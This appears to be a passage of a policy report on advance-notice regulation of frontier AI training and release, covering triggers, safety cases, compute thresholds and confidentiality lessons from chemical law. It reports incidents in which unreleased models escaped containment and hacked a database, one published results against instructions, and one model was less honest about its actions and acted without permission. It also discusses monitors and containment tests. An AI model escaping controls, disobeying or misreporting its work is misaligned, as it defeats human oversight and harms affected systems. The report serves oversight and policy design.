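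Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer may deploy if the regulator misses its deadline. This is defensible for a model that the developer can quickly withdraw, provided the regulator can order the withdrawal and keeps testing after launch, but it is hard to defend for a release that nobody can reverse.

### What a regulator can undo after silence

A model that runs only on its developer's computers is the easiest to withdraw, as Anthropic showed with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Withdrawal stops all further use, including by hospitals and businesses that rely on the model. It can't undo an attack on a power station that someone has already carried out with the model's help, or take back weapon instructions that a user has already received.

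A regulator that misses its deadline can also stop a training run or internal deployment that has since begun. The developer loses money and time, but can resume if the review goes well. If a thief has copied the weights, or the model has copied itself to outside computers, the regulator can no longer control every copy through an order to the developer.

Open release is the hard case, because a regulator that finds a danger after release can warn people but cannot recall the copies. The best open models have also trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

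If the regulator missed its deadline, one solution would be to let the developer offer the model through its own service but not publish the weights until the review was complete. Users would get the model on time, and the regulator could still withdraw it.

This would put open developers at a disadvantage, particularly small ones that cannot afford to run a large model for the public. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait too. A final deadline for the decision, with a right to ask a court to enforce it, would stop the regulator from banning an open model by never deciding on it. Developers abroad could still publish open models without waiting, so the rule would delay the spread of a dangerous capability but might not prevent it. The four-month gap is a rough estimate of how much time defenders have to prepare after reviewers find that capability in a closed model, though the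 gap in a particular skill such as hacking may differ from the gap in general ability.

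## What should trigger a notice for a training run and what evidence it should contain

Most of the mandatory reviews proposed in 2026 would begin shortly before release, which is too late to prevent harm during training and testing. The best arrangement is probably a notice well before a large training run, then a shorter update before high-risk reinforcement learning or internal deployment, when there is a model to test.

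### Five moments for a notice

| Moment | What the regulator can learn | Harm that could already have happened | Cost of a 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The plan, the security of the data centre and a forecast of the model's abilities | None from the new model | Nothing if the developer files early, otherwise a month of idle computers |
| At a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) | Test results for an unfinished model | Theft of the unfinished weights | High if training stops, low if it continues while reviewers test the copy |
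| Before high-risk reinforcement learning | Test results for the pre-trained model, and the safeguards around the tasks it will attempt | Theft or misuse of the pre-trained model | Some idle computers, though smaller experiments can go on |
| Before internal deployment | Test results for a nearly finished model | Attacks on outside systems during training or testing | Staff work without the new model, which slows research |
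| Before release | Test results for the finished model, and a record of how it behaved in internal use | All of the above, plus misuse by staff and damage to the developer's own research | Customers get the model a month later |

Reinforcement learning needs its own entry in the table because the model may run code and use other tools during training. In August 2026 OpenAI said its monitoring had concentrated on frontier reinforcement learning and internal deployment, which it considered its highest-risk work. A law would have to define "high-risk". OpenAI's monitoring rule covers all reinforcement learning that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A regulator could also set its threshold by choosing a reference model.

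Checkpoints are better suited to testing than to pausing a training run, because reviewers can examine a copy of the model while the original keeps training, and stop the run only if they find a problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluation during training as typical of company policies, so developers already plan for such tests.

The difficulty is deciding how far apart to place the checkpoints. *A brief assessment of OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, an older forum post, suggests that a model's risks could change within a threefold increase in computation, or less. With a checkpoint at every threefold increase, a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP would have checkpoints at 10^26 and 3 × 10^26, and two thirds of the computation would come after the second.

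### What happened before release in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving models the public had never been able to use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes both. During a test of hacking ability, a more capable unreleased model and versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards left their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face. Another unreleased model published its benchmark results online, despite instructions to keep them private.

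On 20 September a research model in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

For the unreleased models, a review just before release would have begun after the harm was done. A release trigger would also not cover any test version without safeguards that the developer never intends to release.

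The incidents are weaker evidence that an earlier notice would have prevented anything. A regulator that read OpenAI's containment plan in June might have found it convincing, as OpenAI presumably did. The regulator would have had a better chance of preventing the incidents if its own testers could have tried to break the containment. OpenAI now tests its containment by having its strongest models try to escape, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

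Tests before internal deployment can miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and later restored limited access. A waiting period before internal deployment would therefore work better if a small group of employees could use the model under close monitoring while the regulator reviewed it.

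### When a 30-day window costs nothing

Suppose a developer plans to start a training run on 30 April, and the law gives the regulator 30 days to object.

| | Developer files 60 days early | Developer files on the planned start date |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 March | 30 April |
| Window closes | 31 March | 30 May |
| Training starts | 30 April | 30 May |
| Idle computers | None | 30 days |

The early filer also has 30 days to spare, so a clock stop of two or three weeks would not delay the run. If the late filer rents 100,000 chips at a hypothetical $2 an hour each, the wait costs $144 million. The loss would be smaller if the developer could use the chips for experiments or to serve customers while waiting.

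Filing early is realistic for pre-training, which takes months to prepare. The plan may change after filing, so the law should require an update if the developer adds a lot of computation or now expects a more dangerous model. Only a major change should restart the 30 days.

A 60-day lead time is much less realistic for reinforcement learning, because researchers often choose the next run after seeing the results of the last one. A shorter window would fit better. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller runs provided evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Its chief executive,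 Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days.

These examples suggest that leading developers can tolerate a wait of about two weeks, though they chose the timing themselves and no regulator was involved. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and complains that it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards. A legal wait that applied to every developer would reduce that disadvantage.

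Developers can also use the waiting period. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. It says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

### What a developer can forecast

A notice filed before training can only forecast the model's abilities. Developers can forecast only one quantity well, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that loss falls reliably as developers add computation and data. Developers can use these regularities, known as scaling laws, to estimate a large model's loss from those inputs.

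The regulator cares more about whether the model can hack into a power company or help someone make a weapon than about its loss. Loss is a rough guide to such abilities. Caputo reports that it correlates reasonably well with performance on many practical tasks, but that models sometimes disappoint in use or show abilities nobody predicted.

A notice should forecast a range for each dangerous ability instead of a single value, and explain what the developer will do if the model reaches the top of the range. The regulator can later compare the forecast with the result. After three or four models, it would know which developers tend to underestimate and could examine their next plans more closely.

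Some of the evidence can be firmer, because inspectors can visit the data centre, test its defences and read the results for the developer's previous model. They can also ask for results from smaller training runs, which OpenAI used to gather evidence in August before starting its largest run.

### What the first notice could hold

Haydn Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* lists information that a developer could share before a frontier training run. The table groups most of his items, adds stopping conditions, and shows how a reviewer could use each.

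| Part of the notice | Contents | Use to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Expected FLOP, start and end dates, location and owner of the computers | Check that the figures fit together, and book testers for the end of the run |
| Data | Main sources, any biological sequence data, protection against tampering | Look for data that could teach dangerous skills |
| Expected abilities | Forecast range, and any risk threshold the model may approach | Decide which notices need a longer review |
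| Security | Physical protection, staff vetting, cyber defences | Inspect before training begins |
| Test plan | Tests during and after training, who will run them, and how much time and support they will have | Object to a plan that gives testers three days |
| Stopping conditions | Results or events that pause the run, and who may restart it | Hold the developer to the limits during training |

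Belfield points out that the computation, duration, data and expected ability given in a notice should be roughly consistent. Suppose a notice describes 100,000 chips running for 90 days, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. If the developer reported only 10^26, which would take about 30 days, the reviewer should ask what the chips would be doing for the other 60.

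The stopping conditions should be specific enough for an inspector to check. "We will pause if risks become unacceptable" is useless. OpenAI's internal rule is better. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false. A notice could also state how quickly a pause takes effect. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research workload's model outputs within 35 seconds of an instruction.

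Belfield expects the burden on developers to be small, because they already have this information and preparing the documents would cost a small fraction of what the training run costs. That is plausible for the plan, but the forecasts of dangerous abilities would take more work, particularly if the regulator asked for small test runs to support them.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

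The guidelines cover alignment (getting the model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that a developer:

- review the training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in them
- attack its own isolated environments to find gaps
- keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter
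- track whether a model recognises that it is being tested
- monitor live runs, with an automatic pause for serious alerts

Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. They would include the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

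Safety cases usually concern a system that is ready to deploy, as in the definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that will change during the run, so it must depend more on the controls around the model than on the model's good behaviour. OpenAI says it relies more heavily on isolation and monitoring at this stage for this reason.

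A current project shows which arguments become possible later. In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining four claims:

- Training did not encourage the model to work against its developers.
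- Demanding tests do not provoke it to do so.
- It has not tried to do so during internal use.
- Its reasoning would reveal an attempt.

The developer cannot establish any of these claims in a notice filed before training. It can only describe the tests it will run. It must wait even longer to establish the claim about internal use, because employees must first have used the model. The regulator should therefore expect the safety case to grow at each stage, much as a drug company supplies more evidence for each larger trial.

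OpenAI's guidelines leave the decision with the company's own managers, who may be under pressure to launch. A notify-and-wait law could require the developer to send the same document to the regulator, which would add an outside reader with little new paperwork. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so the regulator would need a separate case for internal deployment. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, says the guidelines should count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident even when safeguards stop it. The attempt itself is useful evidence about the model.

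### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A lighter test would use the substantial equivalence standard from medical device regulation. The developer would show that its new model is as safe as its previous one, and the regulator would let the developer proceed after a short review.

This comparison can show when a new model is worse than its predecessor. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more often went ahead without the user's permission. A regulator that compared the two models on the same tests would have had clear grounds to object.

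Passing the comparison would prove much less. Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 steps, and a model must get every step right with no chance to correct mistakes. A model that succeeds at each step 97% of the time would complete the attack in about 5% of attempts (0.97^100), and one that succeeds 99% of the time would complete it in about 37% (0.99^100). If the old model had the first success rate and the new model the second, a test of single steps would show a difference of two percentage points. A reviewer might easily call the two models equivalent, even though the new one was about eight times as likely to complete the whole attack.

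Real models can often recover from a mistake, and some steps are harder than others, so the exact figures would differ. But the example shows why reviewers need to test complete tasks as well as short questions. Averages can also hide a large gain in one subject. If a model improves by 40 points in biology and stays the same in 19 other subjects, its average rises by only two points.

The predecessor may also be a poor standard. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra could reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, as defined in the company's own safety rules. A second model with the same abilities would be equivalent to Astra but not necessarily safe. As with devices, a mistake in clearing the first model would carry over to the next.

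Substantial equivalence would work best for setting the length of the review. If a developer changed a model's tone or updated its knowledge of current events, and complete-task tests showed no gain in dangerous abilities, a short review would be enough. A new base model, more autonomy or a large new round of reinforcement learning should get the full review period.

### Approving planned changes in advance

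Frequent updates would soon use up the time of both developer and regulator if every one needed a notice. Advance approval of planned changes, which the FDA already allows for device software, could remove many of them. In its first notice a developer might ask for permission to:

- update the model's general knowledge every month
- continue reinforcement learning on mathematics, up to a stated amount of computation
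- correct faults in its answers, provided scores on hacking and biology tests stay below agreed limits

A change outside the plan or a test score above a limit would require a new notice. The developer would keep its records so that inspectors could check them later.

This works only for changes that the agreed tests can measure. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways its existing tests did not cover, so a plan based on those tests could have allowed it. The plan should not cover permission to use new tools, run for longer or reach more systems, even if the weights do not change. Any serious incident should also suspend the plan until the regulator has looked at it.

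### Ways around a compute threshold

A compute threshold is easy to apply before training, and Caputo says it makes regulation fairly predictable and keeps it away from small companies. But he argues that it depends too much on the idea that gains in capability come from larger pre-training runs.

He wrote in early 2025, after the latest large runs had reportedly disappointed several developers. Pre-training has continued since then, as Anthropic's plans for January 2027 show. His objection still applies, because developers can also improve a model in other ways that the threshold does not count.

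**Reasoning training** is the simplest to deal with. The law should count compute from both pre-training and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer uses 9 × 10^25 for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, each part falls below the threshold, but the total exceeds it.

**Splitting a run** calls for the same remedy. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, stops, and later adds another 6 × 10^25, the law should count all the compute used to train the model. This is harder when a second company continues training another company's base model, because it may not know how much compute the first company used. The law would need to require the first company to disclose it.

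**Heavy use at run time** adds no training computation. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and the user can recognise a correct answer, 300 independent attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. A model below the threshold could therefore do dangerous work for someone with enough computers. The rules could address part of this by requiring the developer to state, in a notice before internal deployment, how much computation it will let the model use, and to test the model at that level.

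**Distillation** trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. A teacher model might take 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and its student only 10^24, yet the student could acquire some of the teacher's most dangerous skills. Adding the teacher's computation to the student's total would trigger notice for the student, but also for many harmless small models. A narrower rule could require notice only when the student scores close to the teacher on tests of dangerous abilities. Developers would need records of which models supplied their training data. OpenAI's guidelines already recommend tracing a misaligned model's later uses, including generating data and grading other models.

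The threshold will also become outdated, as the one for computer exports did within two years. A regulator that can adjust it quickly will have less trouble with this, but will still need another kind of trigger for the cases above.

### Triggers based on capability or on the developer

A trigger based on capability targets the danger directly. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief of global affairs called for mandatory, capability-based national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Such a trigger is difficult to apply because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it.

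One solution is to base the trigger on the developer's previous model. Once a company has built a model that passes a set level in hacking or biology, it would have to give notice of every later large training run. The rule would not require early notice for the first model to reach that level. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so the company would have had to give notice of its next large run.

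OpenAI has proposed thresholds based mainly on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is the loss on a different scale, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next tokens. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor the model.

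Developers can forecast loss before training, so they should be able to forecast perplexity too, which is an advantage over a score for hacking. But the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Compute thresholds also miss those reasoning gains. Outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A regulator would need its own private set of texts and a standard way to run the test.

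A trigger based on the developer's size or research spending avoids most of the need to count compute. A large company would have to file even if it split a run, used reinforcement learning, distilled a bigger model or found a more efficient method. The main gap is that a small company with a dangerous model might not have to file, and Caputo expects more firms to reach the frontier if progress depends less on huge pre-training runs. Combining the triggers would help, because large developers would file for all major runs and smaller ones would file if they passed a compute threshold or had already built a model with dangerous abilities.

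Developers abroad are harder to cover, because a government can demand notice from a foreign company that wants to sell a model in its market but has little control over training in another country. It could ask domestic data centres to report large foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order had a separate trigger for computing clusters, set at 10^20 operations a second, so a government can base the duty on the computers as well as the model. Domestic reporting would not cover a company that trains on its own chips overseas. The government would first get notice just before that company sold the model, and might get none if the company published the weights instead.

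## Confidential business information in advance notices

A developer that gives notice 60 days before a training run shows the regulator its plans while rivals still have time to react. A competitor that learned of the start date, the number of chips and the main sources of data could bring forward its own launch or bid for the same data. A report filed after release reveals less, because by then anyone can use the model and work out some of its strengths.

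Chemical makers also worry about disclosing confidential information in advance notices. Bergeson (2026), in *Keeping Secrets Under TSCA Has Never Been Easy*, describes a premanufacture notice as the blueprint for a new chemical, with hundreds of pages of technical detail. She is an industry lawyer, but the description is fair.

An advance notice about a frontier model also contains secrets that matter to people outside the company. A thief could use a description of a data centre's defences to help steal model weights, and a forecast of exceptional hacking ability to choose which weights to steal. These secrets may need protection for longer than commercial ones, which lose much of their value once a rival has a better model.

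### Chemical secrets before 2016

Until 2016, under the old section 14 of TSCA (U.S. Code, *Disclosure of data*, 2005), a firm that wanted to keep part of a chemical notice secret only had to mark it as confidential and send it separately. The section did not require the firm to give reasons, and the claim never expired. The EPA could share the data with other federal officials who needed them, and had to disclose them if that was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. State officials and doctors had no right to see them.

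In 2005, GAO reported an EPA estimate that about 95% of premanufacture notices contained at least one secrecy claim. A notice that withheld only a supplier's name would count towards that figure, so the figure does not show how much information firms withheld. The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and firms withdrew nearly all of them. It chose claims it already suspected, mostly about health and safety studies, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about the rest. A 1992 EPA study had found extensive problems with inappropriate claims, but the agency lacked the staff to challenge many.

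Secrecy also kept useful information from other regulators. Illinois officials who got access to some of the data for a study found the toxicity information useful for emergency planning. They also found companies that had apparently given the EPA information they should have given the state as well. Industry representatives told GAO that they would accept state access, with safeguards, and a requirement to renew confidentiality claims after five years or more. Congress added both in 2016 and set the renewal period at ten years.

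### Section 14 since 2016

A firm must now make four statements with each claim, under the current section 14 in U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*:

- It has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential.
- No other federal law requires disclosure.
- It has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position.
- It has a reasonable basis to believe that nobody could readily discover the information by reverse engineering.

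A company official certifies that the statements are true. The firm must usually also give detailed reasons for keeping information confidential, but not for manufacturing processes, customers, sales, production volumes, specific uses or the identity of a chemical that is not yet on sale. Congress therefore gave some of the strongest protection to the most sensitive information in an advance notice.

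Confidentiality claimed in an advance notice can continue after the product launches. In December 2024 a federal appeals court upheld most of the EPA's confidentiality rule. According to Midpage's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2024), a claim that a firm made before selling a chemical remains exempt from justification and review until someone makes a new claim. The court struck down one part of the rule, which, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Confidentiality Protections Upheld by D.C. Circuit Court*, had required companies that knew a chemical only by a code number to claim secrecy for an identity they did not know. An AI law could create a similar problem for a company that builds on another developer's model.

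A firm cannot use a secrecy claim to withhold a health and safety study, even for a chemical still under review. The EPA must remove details from the study that would reveal how the firm makes the chemical or the proportions in a mixture. Congress wrote this rule into the original Act.

Several groups can see information that the public cannot. A state that has agreed to protect this information can request it. A doctor or nurse treating someone exposed to a chemical can get it by explaining the need in writing and signing a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, doctors and first responders can get it first and complete any paperwork later.

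### How the EPA checks secrecy claims

The EPA has 90 days to review a secrecy claim. It must review every claim for the identity of a chemical already on sale, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need justification. It meets the second requirement by checking every fourth submission. If it misses the deadline, the information stays secret, although since 2016 a new chemical has had to stay off the market until the EPA acts.

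The EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received from June 2016 to 1 April 2025. Of the 10,693 cases with a final decision, the EPA approved all the claims in 6,483 (61%), denied all of them in 3,042 (28%) and split its decision in 1,168 (11%). Firms withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. The totals imply that about 7,520 cases were still awaiting a decision, but the page lists 17,364, which is probably an error.

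The EPA seems to have become stricter about confidentiality claims. The Environmental Defense Fund calculated that the agency had approved 97.8% of an early batch of claims in whole or in part. A comparison with the totals the EPA published for October 2024 suggests that it denied all the claims in 196 of the 464 cases (42%) it decided over the next six months. Later corrections to the data may affect that figure. A denial can result from poor paperwork, so it does not prove that the firm was hiding a risk.

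Outsiders have trouble judging these decisions. EDF found that the EPA had used the same sentence to explain 608 approvals. In it, the EPA asserted that the firm had met the legal requirements but did not describe what kind of information was secret.

Claims that need justification now expire after ten years unless the firm renews them. For a claim made on 1 July 2016, the EPA had to warn the firm by 2 May 2026, and the firm had to request an extension by 1 June. According to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026), the EPA has stated that it no longer has to protect the information if the firm misses its deadline.

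*EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (Marrapese, 2026) reports that the EPA's first list of expiring confidentiality claims, published on 23 April 2026, contained 294 claims. The EPA expected the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027, according to *EPA Prepares For TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns And Litigation* (Boucher, 2026). Companies complained about the paperwork and feared that warnings would go to employees who had left. A company can renew a claim indefinitely, as long as it can keep justifying the secrecy.

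### The dispute over 84 unredacted notices

A chemical maker files two versions of its notice, a complete one for the EPA and a public one with the confidential information removed. The U.S. Code requires the EPA to announce the notice within five working days, but the announcement usually names only the chemical's general class. A federal judge has ruled that the agency must also release the non-confidential information within five days, according to The Daily Climate's *EPA must increase transparency on chemical reviews, judge rules*.

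In 2020 EDF and four other groups sued the EPA, claiming that its public files were incomplete and too heavily redacted. In December 2025 the court ordered the EPA to give the groups complete copies of 84 notices, according to Bergeson and Boucher, or several hundred, according to Keller and Heckman's *TSCA CBI Claims Face Heightened Litigation and Imminent Expiration Deadlines* (2026). The groups could discuss the confidential information only in sealed filings and closed hearings.

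Bergeson objects that the EPA negotiated these terms without the firms whose secrets were at stake, and that the terms protect those secrets less well than the EPA's own procedures do. One of those firms, Arkema, sued in March 2026 to stop the release. Bloomberg Law's *Court Delays Release of Chemical Information from Arkema, Others* (2026) reported that the court then gave the EPA until 22 May so the parties could try to resolve Arkema's concerns.

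The case shows that a court can order access for outsiders without making a file public. But six years of litigation is too slow for AI, so a law on frontier notices would need to specify in advance who may see the full file and how a developer can object.

### What outsiders can check

| Notice | Before the decision | After the decision | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical | General class, uses and a redacted notice | Safety studies and the EPA's finding, with deletions | Some of the evidence on risk, often without the chemical's exact identity |
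| Large merger | Usually nothing from the agencies | Names if they end the wait early, and evidence if they sue | Annual totals and the cases that reach court |
| 510(k) device | Usually nothing if the firm has kept its plans secret | A summary, within 30 days of clearance | The predicate, the comparison and the conclusions drawn from tests |

Merger filings are the most secret. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act exempts them from public records requests, and federal appeals courts ruled in 1985 that the FTC could not give them to state attorneys general without the companies' consent. The agencies must publish a notice when they end a waiting period early. In fiscal 2025 they ended only about 13% of waiting periods early, so for most deals the public had to rely on the companies' announcements.

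The public can see more of a device's file after the FDA clears it. The 510(k) summary names the predicate (the existing device used for comparison) and explains why the new device is equivalent, so a doctor or competitor can question the comparison. Instead of writing a summary, a firm can promise to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks, with trade secrets removed. Outsiders learn much less about refusals, because the FDA's public database lists cleared devices.

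The device model is the most useful of these for AI. A developer could keep its plans secret until launch, then publish the test results and reasoning the regulator relied on.

### Public records and the right to property

Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the agency can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had requested data on how much each shop received from the food stamp programme. Lower courts had generally asked whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

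A plan for a frontier training run would easily meet that definition if the regulator had promised to keep it secret. Even so, a 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, though courts disagree about what counts as harm to a business. Congress can also set a stricter standard for a particular kind of notice, as it did in section 14 of TSCA.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) limits how far Congress can change the rules after a firm has filed. Monsanto had given the EPA test data in order to sell pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and the government may have to pay for disclosing them if it has promised to keep them secret. Pesticide law contained such a promise from 1972 to 1978. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted later, because it knew by then that the EPA could disclose them and chose to file anyway.

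Congress should decide at the outset which parts of an AI notice will become public, because a promise of complete secrecy could be hard to reverse.

Even clearly warning developers that their information may be disclosed might not be enough to defeat a takings claim. The Court's reasoning in *Monsanto* depended partly on the firm getting a valuable benefit, permission to sell a pesticide, in exchange for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court declined to treat permission to sell raisins as a similar benefit. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. An AI developer could argue that training a model, like selling raisins, is an ordinary business activity. The argument is stronger against publishing a training method than against publishing a short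 statement of a model's dangers.

### Redactions in AI law

California's SB 53 lets a developer remove information from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require the state to check each deletion. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law, so the public may never see them. New York's RAISE Act will also allow redactions from January 2027.

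In the EU, a company that has signed the Code of Practice must send the AI Office its model report without deletions, except where national security law requires them. The company publishes only a summary, when one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code.

The US executive order of June 2026 makes its voluntary review subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual property protection". Ropes & Gray (2026) advised developers to examine the detailed terms before taking part, because officials had yet to negotiate them. The firm also warned that information companies share about software flaws could later be subpoenaed. Chemical firms are better protected, since they can sue under section 14 to stop a disclosure, and anyone who deliberately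 leaks their secrets faces up to a year in prison.

The order's test of hacking ability is classified, so the public cannot see what score qualifies a model for review. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that nobody outside government gets the usual chance to comment on the standard. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency.

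Outsiders couldn't tell if officials reviewed only one of two models with similar scores. Publishing how many models were tested and how many qualified would reveal little to hackers. A reviewer with a security clearance could compare the individual decisions.

### Who should see what

The regulator could receive the full file for a frontier AI notice, while the public gets a summary and a few cleared outsiders, such as scientists and auditors, also get access.

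| Part of the file | Regulator | Cleared outsiders | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation and start date | Exact figures | Exact figures | An approximate range, after training begins |
| Data centre security | Full plan | Security specialists only | Whether the site passed inspection |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Results and methods | Results and methods | Scores and conclusions, at release |
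| Deletions | Full text and reasons | Full text and reasons | The type of information and an expiry date |

The rule on chemical safety studies is a good starting point for the test results, but the public version should give the results without the instructions for carrying out an attack. A toxicity study rarely helps anyone poison people, whereas the record of a successful test attack might help a criminal repeat it.

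Every extra reader increases the risk of a leak. If each of 20 readers independently had a 1% chance of leaking a file in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. With 100 readers, it would be about 63%. When the EPA shares secrets with other agencies, its precautions include security briefings, locked storage and keeping the data off internet-connected systems. An AI regulator would need stronger precautions because foreign intelligence services would want its files. It could let outsiders read the most sensitive pages only in a secure room, and leave out details that no reviewer needs.

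Officials could also favour particular companies or critics when they choose which outsiders may read a notice. A law could reduce this risk by setting public qualifications, barring people who work for a rival or hold its shares, and having an independent body choose the readers. The developer should be able to object to a reader with a conflict of interest, but a general veto would let it exclude its critics.

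The public cannot tell whether a redacted passage contains a real secret or an embarrassing result. The EPA rejected at least some confidentiality claims in 39% of the cases it decided, so a regulator should not rely on a developer's word alone. An AI regulator that received 20 notices a year could check every redaction, which the EPA cannot do with thousands of cases. It could also keep security details secret by default but publish the test summary on a fixed date unless it found a continuing danger.

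When the developer files, the regulator could publish a cryptographic hash of the full document, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one word. Anyone who later had the full document could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since filing. The hash would not show that the developer's claims were true, so the cleared outsiders would still need to repeat some of the tests.
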